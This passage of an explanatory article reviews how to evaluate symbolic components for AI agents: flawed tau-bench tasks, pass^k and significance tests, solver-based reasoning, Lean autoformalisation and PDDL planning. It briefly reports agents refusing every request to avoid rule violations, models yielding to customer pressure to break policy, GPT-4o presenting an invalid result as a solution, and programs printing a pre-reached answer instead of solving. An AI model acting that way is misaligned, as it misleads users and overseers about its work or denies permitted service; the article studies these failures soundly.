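Correcting the tasks raised GPT-5's score by about twice as many points as SABER had, with no change to the agent. On the corrected tasks, SABER's benefit almost disappeared for GPT-5 but grew for the other two models. Faulty tasks can therefore exaggerate or hide a gain.

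Amazon's follow-up, τ²-Bench Verified, corrected the newer benchmark, and Sierra adopted many of its fixes in τ³-bench. By Cao's count, τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policy unchanged. The policy lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. It doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights. One revised task permits this and another refuses it, based on different instructions to the simulated customer. A checker that applies one reading of the policy consistently could easily fail one of these tasks.

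Scoring can also go wrong when the policy is clear. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly added \$402 and \$306 to get \$708, but failed because the scoring software required \$1,628, which included the cancelled trips. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench task by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the reference solution.

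Faults like these don't always change which agent scores higher. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that use the command line. The most common defect was a mismatch between the instructions and what the scoring software checked. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. This is more reassuring for comparisons between very different agents than for comparisons between two versions of one agent whose results differ on only a few tasks, particularly if the difference concerns rules that the answer key gets wrong.

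### Task success and rule violations

An airline would want to know separately whether the agent did what the customer needed and whether it broke any rules, but a single success rate combines the two. An agent that refuses every request breaks none of the cancellation rules, and it may pass any task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Veritas* (2026) identifies a group of τ²-bench tasks on which the scoring can't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing. On 33 others, an idle agent fails but at least one slightly wrong run passes, and the scoring catches only 53% of slightly wrong runs on average.

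An agent can also break a rule and still pass a check of the final database. If the policy requires explicit confirmation before a charge, an agent that charges first and asks afterwards may leave the database in the correct state.

Failures also differ in seriousness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks for web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card details. In their own runs, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

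Agents with similar scores can differ widely in how easily customers talk them into breaking rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable at completing tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

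Researchers should report at least four numbers for each arm: tasks completed without a violation, violations attempted, violations carried out, and permitted requests refused. An enforced check that works blocks every violation it covers, so a drop in those violations is little evidence that the agent has become more useful. The experiment needs to test whether the agent completes more tasks with the check in place, or gives up and turns away customers who qualify.

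### Succeeding every time

An airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every day. The τ-bench family therefore also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* separate attempts. The ordinary success rate is pass^1. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, then over eight attempts

$$\text{pass}^8=0.9^8\approx0.43$$

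An agent that always completes the same 90% of the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. An agent that makes occasional mistakes on all the tasks can have the same pass^1 but a lower pass^8.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task more than *k* times, or exactly *k* times. For *T* tasks, with *c* successes in *n* attempts at task *i*, the estimator that Kirgis and colleagues use is

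$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent completes a task in six of eight attempts, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

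A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as completed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use the tools of real products, reports both measures for three attempts. The model Kimi-K3 succeeded on 73.8% of attempts, completing 87.6% of tasks at least once and 58.8% all three times. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the last two figures would be about 98% and 40%, so tasks vary in difficulty for the model.

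A check that gives the same result every time should raise pass^k most when the agent knows the rule but occasionally forgets it. Flawed tasks can hide this improvement. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks to be flawed. Across 13 models, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies less than 2% on the flawed ones.

### How much fifty tasks can show

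In the invented example above, the enforced arm completed 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%. If those tasks are a random sample of the requests that such an agent might meet, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.70\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{50}}\approx0.70\pm0.13$$

The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The arm that was offered the tool completed 34 tasks, and a difference of one task is not evidence that either arm is better. Dropping the flawed half of the benchmark makes the remaining results more meaningful but widens the interval to about 18 percentage points either way.

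A better comparison uses the fact that both arms attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both complete, or both fail, say nothing about which is better. The McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, looks only at the tasks on which they differ. Let *b* be the number that only the enforced arm completed and *c* the number that only the other arm completed. If the enforced check made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With large enough numbers, researchers can compute

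$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and treat a value above 3.84 as significant at the usual 5% level. With only a few such tasks, they should calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly.

Suppose the enforced arm completes five more tasks than the other on a 50-task benchmark, a difference of 10 points. If it gained five tasks and lost none, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If it gained eight and lost three, the probability is about 23%. The smallest lead that can bring the probability below 5% is six tasks, or 12 points, and only if the enforced arm lost none.

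Chance variation between runs makes a real gain harder to detect. In Cao's tests, GPT-5 completed one airline task in two of four attempts. On a task like that, two runs of the same agent will have different outcomes about half the time. Repeating each task reduces this noise and lets the experimenter compare the two arms' average success task by task. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so four attempts at each of 50 tasks provide less evidence than 200 independent results would.

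A useful component can also fail to show a significant gain on a small benchmark. Suppose a check fixes 10% of tasks and breaks 5%, for a net gain of 5 percentage points. With one attempt per task, an experimenter would need roughly 470 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result. τ²-bench has 279 tasks across its three domains.

### Cost, shortcuts and unseen tasks

An elaborate agent should also have to beat a simple one that costs the same to run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, concluded that the leading agents of the time were needlessly complex and costly because researchers focused narrowly on accuracy. They also argued that the field was mistaken about where gains in accuracy came from. If a rule checker doubles the number of model calls, a natural baseline is the same agent without the checker, given the rules in its prompt and twice as many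 calls, which it could use to review its own actions.

The leaderboard project later measured cost across 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and harness differed by only two points in accuracy, but one cost \$171 to run and the other \$1,577. Setting a model to reason for longer left accuracy unchanged or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons.

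Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better with one browsing harness and OpenAI models with another. A symbolic component that helps one model may therefore not help another, so the four arms need to be tested on several models.

The 2024 paper's other main criticism was that many benchmarks had inadequate holdout sets (tasks that developers can't see while they build their agents), and some had none. Agents could then take shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark. The leaderboard team found a direct case in τ-bench, whose official code included an agent with test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

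Hand-written rules can also leak answers, though less obviously. Zhang and colleagues dropped the rule on partly flown bookings to match the reference solutions. This may have been a sensible repair, but it fitted the checks to the tasks that would score them. A stricter procedure is to write the checks from the policy alone, then test them unchanged on tasks that nobody involved has seen.

Experimenters can learn more by reading the conversations as well as the scores, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. Two arms may differ on only about ten of 50 tasks, few enough for a person to read every one. They could then tell whether the check stopped a real violation or enforced a mistaken reading of the policy, or whether the simulated customer said something different the second time.

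## Does passing calculation and logic to a solver give more correct answers?

Sums and logic puzzles are easier to study than customer service because each has a right answer that a program can compute. The usual method is translate-then-solve, in which the model formalises the question and a solver answers it, as in Kautz's puzzle about houses and pets. This method produced large gains with the language models of 2022 and 2023, and it can still do so with small models. Current reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, now get many of the same problems right without a solver. For these models, the method matters most when the working is too long to write out or when someone needs proof that the answer is correct.

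### Three people and three chairs

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle small enough to solve by hand. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from the left. Ann is to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. Suppose the question is who sits in chair 1.

The model first writes a formal version. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three people's chair numbers, the conditions are

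$$a,b,c\in\{1,2,3\},\qquad a\neq b,\; a\neq c,\; b\neq c,\qquad a<b,\qquad c\neq 1$$

Only the last two conditions come from the clues. The model has to supply the others, including the unstated rule that two people can't share a chair.

The solver then searches for values that meet every condition. Three of the six possible seatings put Ann to the left of Bob, and one of those puts Cy in chair 1, which leaves Ann–Bob–Cy and Ann–Cy–Bob. A solver that stops at the first of these has found a possible seating but has not yet shown who must be in chair 1. To settle that, the program adds the condition *a* ≠ 1 and runs the solver again. No seating fits, so Ann must be in chair 1. (Larger puzzles have too many arrangements to list, and solvers save time by ruling out whole groups of them at once.)

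If the model uses a name it never defined, or writes conditions that contradict each other, the solver returns an error or reports that no solution exists. The harness passes this message back to the model, which tries to repair the formal version. But if the model reverses a clue and writes *b* < *a*, the solver runs normally and puts Bob in chair 1, with no error message to prompt a repair.

### The early gains, and what reasoning models do now

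In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trace the method to a few systems published in 2023. In two of them, PAL (Program-Aided Language Models) and Program of Thoughts, the model writes its reasoning as a Python program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. In Logic-LM and LINC, the model writes logical formulas for a solver.

PAL used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and correctly answered 72.0% of the grade-school word problems in the benchmark GSM8K. Codex scored 65.6% when reasoning in text, so using Python programs added only about six percentage points. The often-quoted gain of 15 points compares PAL with PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that reasoned in text. Program of Thoughts, also with Codex, gained about 12 points on average over reasoning in text, across a range of mathematical and financial questions.

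Logic-LM chooses a formal language to suit each kind of problem and uses the solver's error messages to correct its translations. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it improved on reasoning in text by an average of 18.4% across five logic benchmarks. LINC translates each problem several times and takes a majority vote over the results, which reduces the effect of translation errors (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). With GPT-4, LINC gained 26 points on ProofWriter, where software generates the sentences from templates. On FOLIO, where people wrote the sentences, it did about as well as reasoning in text. This suggests the solver helped most when the language was easy to translate.

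*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on the hardest problems in PrOntoQA, a benchmark of step-by-step deductions. The 2025 reasoning models got nearly every answer right without a solver. Much smaller models did about as well with Z3, a widely used solver, while using far less computation.

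Amonkar and colleagues found that reasoning models often solve the problem themselves even when the prompt tells them to leave the solving to a program. They studied 2,000 attempts by three open models at scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. In 85% of attempts, the model worked on the solution before writing its program, and in 77% it reached a complete answer in that work. Of the complete answers that could be checked, 2% were wrong for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

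The programs don't seem to have improved on these answers. About one in ten failed to run. Most of the others searched for a solution from scratch. These corrected 32% of the 84 wrong answers in the model's working, and agreed with at least 93% of the right ones. At these rates, if the model got 10 problems out of 100 wrong, running the program would fix about three of them and replace up to six correct answers with wrong ones. In 37 of the 84 cases, the program printed the same wrong answer as the working. A likely reason is that the model misread the problem and wrote the mistake into both the working and the program.

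Amonkar and colleagues found 47 programs that did not solve the problem but printed the answer the model had already reached, so the output was wrong whenever the model was. They largely prevented this by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and giving the program the values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the models' working without lowering accuracy.

### How a gain becomes a loss

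A simple model explains why the same solver can help one language model and hurt another. Let *f* be the chance that the formal version is faithful to the question, *s* the chance that the solver then finishes, and *r* whatever a fallback recovers. Accuracy is roughly

$$A\approx f\,s+r$$

Suppose that 85% of translations are faithful, the solver always finishes and there is no fallback. Accuracy is then 85%. Using the solver raises accuracy by five points for a model that would get 80% of answers right directly, but lowers it by ten points for a model that would get 95% right, even though the solver never makes a mistake.

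A fallback helps only when the harness can detect the failure. Suppose a third of the unfaithful translations (5% of all problems) cause an error, and the model answers those problems directly. If it is as accurate on those problems as on the others, the fallback adds 4 percentage points to the weaker model's accuracy and 4.75 to the stronger model's.

| | Direct accuracy 80% | Direct accuracy 95% |
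|---|---|---|
| Solver, no fallback | 85% (gain of 5 points) | 85% (loss of 10) |
| Solver, direct answer after an error | 89% (gain of 9) | 89.75% (loss of 5.25) |

The stronger model still loses because on 10% of problems the solver returns a wrong answer without any warning. Let *u* be the share of such problems and *D* the model's direct accuracy. With this kind of fallback, using the solver pays only if

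$$\frac{fs}{fs+u}>D$$

The left-hand side is the solver's accuracy on the problems where it returns an answer. In the example it is 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, which is higher than 80% but lower than 95%.

The estimate for the fallback is probably too high, since problems that are hard to translate are likely to be hard to answer directly as well. On the other hand, an unfaithful translation can give the right answer by luck, especially to a yes-or-no question. Even with both corrections, a solver improves accuracy only if silent errors are rare, and they must be rarer still when the model is more accurate on its own.

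### Formal versions that run but mean something else

The best measurements of silent errors come from mathematics, where researchers translate ordinary statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean compiles any well-formed statement, even if it doesn't mean what the mathematician intended. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 with 227 statements from university textbooks. The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Three mathematical reviewers then examined the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong, nearly a quarter of all the statements.

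Repair may even cause such errors, because a model given only the message that its version does not compile can remove the error by changing the meaning. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the additional versions that compiled failed the faithfulness test.

*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows how this happens. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't compile that step, so the repair loop corrects the student's mistake, and the checker then accepts a step the student never wrote. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones.

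Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a subtler case from another study. Researchers gave a translation model the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The model's translation restricted *x* to whole numbers, which the original step did not. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

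A small change in word order can also make a statement trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) reaches a maximum. One plausible Lean version states only that for each point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of translations changed the meaning in some way.

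Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the textbook statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of Claude Opus 5.5's, but only 21% of its own, which it wrote without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, including Claude Opus 5.5's own, and classed only four as translation errors, less than 1% of everything the two models translated. The true error rate may be a few percent, because human audits of earlier systems found that about 4% of the translations the judges accepted were unfaithful. *f* has still clearly risen since GPT-5.2, but direct accuracy has risen too, so better translation does not necessarily improve the solver's results relative to direct answers.

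Textbook theorems are also easier to translate than most practical material. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed software. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. When asked to describe one particular program, Claude essentially reproduced the published description of the general algorithm behind it.

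One remedy is to check the translation for errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. If a solver finds that the two logical versions are not equivalent, some meaning has probably been lost. Rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But the test would miss a misreading that carries through all three translations.

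### A router on a Raspberry Pi

If a solver's benefit depends on how accurately the model answers without it, small models should benefit most. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) ran Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. A router first labels each part of a question as, for example, a command, a number or an operator, and compares the sequence of labels with patterns it has learned. "Calculate 4 + 3" matches the pattern for arithmetic and goes straight to a calculator. Algebra and logic questions go to their own solvers, and only word problems reach the language model.

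With up to 512 tokens (fragments of text) for each word problem, the system answered 98.3% of trials correctly on 100 test prompts. Program of Thoughts, using the same model, scored 72.0%. An agent that was offered the same solvers and had to choose among them scored 58.7%. The 100 prompts were divided equally among four types, and the results varied widely between them:

| Type of prompt | Router | Program of Thoughts | Agent offered the solvers | Contribution to router's lead over Program of Thoughts |
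|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 96% | 95% | 1.0 points |
| Algebra | 100% | 88% | 76% | 3.0 points |
| Logic | 100% | 16% | 59% | 21.0 points |
| Word problems | 93.3% | 88% | 5% | 1.3 points |
| All | 98.3% | 72.0% | 58.7% | 26.3 points |

Logic questions account for 21 of the 26.3 points by which the router leads Program of Thoughts. Without them, the router would lead by about 98% to 91%. The logic questions had yes-or-no answers, so Program of Thoughts' score of 16% on them is far worse than guessing. Many of its Python programs must have crashed or printed something that didn't count as an answer. If it had guessed at random on every logic question, its overall score would have been about 80%.

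More than half of the router's 40-point lead over the agent comes from word problems, for which neither system had a useful solver. The router let the model reason for up to 512 tokens, whereas the agent had to reply with a single tool call. When Sadhu and colleagues limited the router to 30 tokens, its score on word problems fell to 12%, its overall score to 78.0%, and its lead over the agent to 19 points. This smaller lead is a better measure of what routing and solvers contributed. Most of it comes from logic and algebra, where the agent often failed to call the right solver or wrote the call incorrectly.

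The study doesn't show how well Phi-4-mini would have done on logic and algebra with enough tokens to reason. Without solvers, the team tested it with at most 30 tokens, and it scored 37.3% overall. On word problems, raising the limit from 30 to 300 tokens and asking for step-by-step reasoning lifted accuracy from 18.7% to 92.0% without a solver. The same changes might have produced some of the gain that the team credits to the logic and algebra solvers.

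The routing task was also easy, because each type of prompt came from its own dataset or section of a dataset and had its own style. Hand-written patterns sorted all 100 prompts correctly too. Real users mix their requests and phrase them less predictably. Still, the results show that a small model becomes much more accurate when software recognises a sum and computes it exactly.

### Small models that have to translate for themselves

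The router's solvers received text in a predictable format, so the language model had nothing to translate. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) tested the full translate-then-solve method on a laptop. The task in each puzzle was to work out the order of several items from clues such as "the red book is to the left of the blue one". The model wrote each clue as a formal constraint and quoted the words it came from. In one version, the solver used the model's constraints unchanged. In another, a fixed program first compared each constraint with the quoted words and corrected certain errors, such as a reversed "before".

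| Model and puzzles | Direct answer | Solver | Solver with checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, puzzles from a public benchmark | 31.7% | 27.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, the same puzzles | 35.0% | 10.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, generated puzzles with simple ordering clues | 67.5% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, generated puzzles with rules about groups | 85.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, puzzles with rules about groups | 18.3% | 0.8% | 4.2% |

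In every row, the plain solver did worse than the direct answer. Gemma's results on the public puzzles show why. 93% of its formal versions ran, but only 11% gave the right answer. After repair, all of them ran but only 37.5% were right, because half of the constraints the puzzles required were missing or wrong.

Qwen's 93.3% fits the error model almost exactly. After repair, 94.2% of its formal versions matched the puzzle completely, and 99.1% of those led to the right answer. None of the other versions did, so the overall share of right answers is the product of the two rates, 93.3%.

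Much of that success came from the repair program. On the public puzzles, Qwen alone wrote 48% of the required constraints correctly, and repair raised this to 98%. Ramírez and Alvarez had also kept only the puzzles that fitted their formal language, and a fixed translator and solver answered all 120 of them without a language model. The result is therefore better evidence that a narrow, well-understood kind of problem helps than that a small model can translate puzzles well.

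The comparison is also biased toward the solver, because direct answers were limited to 128 tokens while formal versions could use over 1,000. Qwen's direct accuracy fell to 2.5% on puzzles with seven items, but it might have been much higher with more tokens for reasoning.

### A puzzle that a model called impossible

Some problems take too many steps to write out in text, even for a model that reasons well. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles grew large enough. The models had to write out every move and could not run code. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) replied in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the drop was due more to this restriction than to a failure to reason.

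In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 8,191 for 13 disks. At about eight tokens a move, listing them exceeds the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. Even with unlimited space, a model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would get the whole sequence right only 44% of the time. A short program can print all the moves without error.

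Khan and colleagues then tested models on a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve the version with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles like this one "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved that version by searching through the possible positions.

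With 20 pairs and a boat for four, the number of positions is too large for a simple search. GPT-4o wrote a program that carried out a flawed strategy, and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also started with a flawed strategy, but it simulated the crossing in Python, found the failure and switched to a method that worked. The interpreter ran both models' code correctly, but o4-mini succeeded because it used the interpreter to test its plan.

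These few recorded conversations can't show how often either model would succeed. But the five-pair puzzle is a fair before-and-after comparison, and it shows that a failure in text can disappear when the model can run a search. It doesn't show whether an agent gains from a planner, which does this kind of search over actions.

### Why proof checking is the strongest case

A proof in a formal language is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the steps can take great ingenuity, but checking them is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes formal proof well suited to language models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so only the checker, a much smaller program, needs to be reliable.

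Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$$

The checker identifies the valid proof. Sixty ordinary answers from a model that is right 5% of the time would probably include a right answer too, but nobody could tell which it was. A checker therefore makes it possible to compensate for an unreliable model by running it more times. In the error model's terms, every mistake in the proof is a visible failure once the statement is fixed.

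Formal verification is now practical for large amounts of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs once took specialists years. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a given size, not just those a fuzz test tried.

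OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, explains that software automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. False statements had no valid proof, and the attempts to prove them exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Automatic conversion also removes one source of silent error, because the model doesn't choose the statements it must prove.

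EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. The proofs show that 239 test programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs smaller than 64 MB and on a formal model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could meet that standard and still return wrong results that no test checks for, and the guarantee doesn't cover functions that no fuzz test calls.

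A proof checker also can't determine whether someone has proved the right statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed.

Mathematicians can guard against this by fixing the statement beforehand. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete Lean proof of the theorem. Claude wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. No one could read the whole proof, but the theorem's statement takes one line, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that this line matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mathlib also already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Claude and the Anthropic researcher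 Levent Alpöge proved it two months later. Novaknown calls this existing definition the proof's strongest point, since the most common way to fool a checker is to prove a slightly different statement.

Few organisations have formalised their own rules the way Mathlib formalises mathematics, so an airline that wanted a proof about a refund would first have to formalise its refund policy correctly.

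## Does planning with an explicit symbolic model of the world help?

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It needs a formal description of the situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. Planners greatly improved GPT-4's results in 2023, and symbolic action models still help small models that control simulated household robots. The strongest reasoning models can now find plans about as well as planners if given the same formal description. Both approaches still need someone to write the description and a way to establish that its facts are true.

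### A wineglass and a dishwasher

Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file contains the general rules, including the available actions. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A domain file for a household robot might contain this action:

```
(:action putin
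  :parameters (?item ?container)
  :precondition (and (holding ?item) (near ?container)
                     (open ?container))
  :effect (and (inside ?item ?container) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?item))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for objects. To put a wineglass in a dishwasher, the robot must be holding the glass and standing near the dishwasher, and the door must be open. These are the preconditions. The action's effects are that the glass is inside, the hand is empty and the robot no longer holds the glass.

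A planner treats a situation as a set of facts, *s*. An action *a* is applicable if *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the new situation

$$s'=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup \text{add}(a)$$

where del(*a*) is the set of facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the set that it makes true.

Suppose the glass is on the table, the dishwasher is closed and the robot's hand is empty. The planner works out the result of each applicable action, then of each action that could follow, until it reaches a situation where the goal is met. With ten applicable actions at every step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. Planners therefore use heuristics, which are quick estimates of the distance to the goal, to decide what to explore first. A common way to get such an estimate is to assume that actions never make anything false, which makes the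 problem much easier to solve.

The planner might return this plan: walk to the glass, grab it, walk to the dishwasher, open the door, put the glass in. The plan is valid in the model if every action is applicable when it is reached and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan can still fail in the kitchen. A robot with one hand can't open the door while holding the glass, but the planner will put that step first only if the domain file lists an empty hand as a precondition for opening. If the glass is in the sink and not where the model places it, the robot will fail to grab it even if the rules are correct. Some studies measure only validity in the model, while others test whether the plan works in the environment.

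### Writing the problem or proposing the plan

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the problem file from an English description. They assumed a human expert had already written the domain file. Fast Downward, a standard planner, then searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the result into English.

They tried this on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, such as stacking blocks and mixing cocktails. GPT-4 alone, with a worked example in its prompt, found valid plans for 24 of the 140 tasks. With the planner, it solved 97. But the planner couldn't correct a bad translation. In one blocks problem, GPT-4 made up a fact called "empty" and left out the fact that one block was on the table. Adding a sample translation to the prompt fixed this. Without one, GPT-4 and the planner together solved no tasks. The English descriptions already stated all the relevant facts, so these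 results measure whether plans were valid in the symbolic model.

In a 2024 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, which *One STEP at a time* (2024) summarises, the model proposes plans and external verifiers check them. If a plan puts the glass in before opening the door, a verifier can report which step failed and which precondition was missing, and the model tries again. The model does the searching instead of a planner, but the verifier needs the same domain file that a planner would.

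*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse, while feedback from a sound external verifier improved them. The paper reports a similar test with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller models, in simulators built from PDDL files. Inapplicable actions ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks without a critic, and 66% when a second call to the same model reviewed each action. The critic also rejected so many proposals that 15% of attempts ran out of steps.

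Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should stop inapplicable actions before they run. They leave open whether the agents would then recover and reach the goal.

### Planning without a planner

Much of the early evidence that language models can't plan came from PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes its 600 Blocksworld problems, in which a hand rearranges three to five blocks. A "mystery" version disguises the names to test whether models rely on common-sense knowledge about blocks. Early models often wrote plausible plans that failed validation, especially when the names were disguised.

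Reasoning models have changed this. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 much harder tasks, some with as many as 477 blocks, in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received the PDDL files as text and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task. A validator checked every plan.

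| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the best planner, and it solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved seven fewer tasks in total with the names disguised.

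The two kinds of solver have different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 snack-preparation tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the rover tasks, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini only 16. Running both and keeping any plan that passed the validator would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks. The planner would be worth running even alongside a very capable model, because it needs only one processor core and often finishes within seconds.

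A planner with enough time can also prove that no plan exists. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the older models recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts. They also cite a study in which OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models have improved at recognising unsolvable tasks.

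Their models worked without a planner but still relied on a symbolic model of the world, in the form of PDDL files that stated every rule and starting fact precisely. An agent in a real kitchen would need another source for this information.

### Who decides that the glass is on the table?

Harnad's symbol grounding problem becomes an engineering problem here, because the system has to determine from camera images whether the glass is on the table. An agent often sees only part of a room. Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online Grounding of PDDL Domains by Acting and Sensing in Unknown Environments* that such an agent must move around to gather information before it can fill in the planning model.

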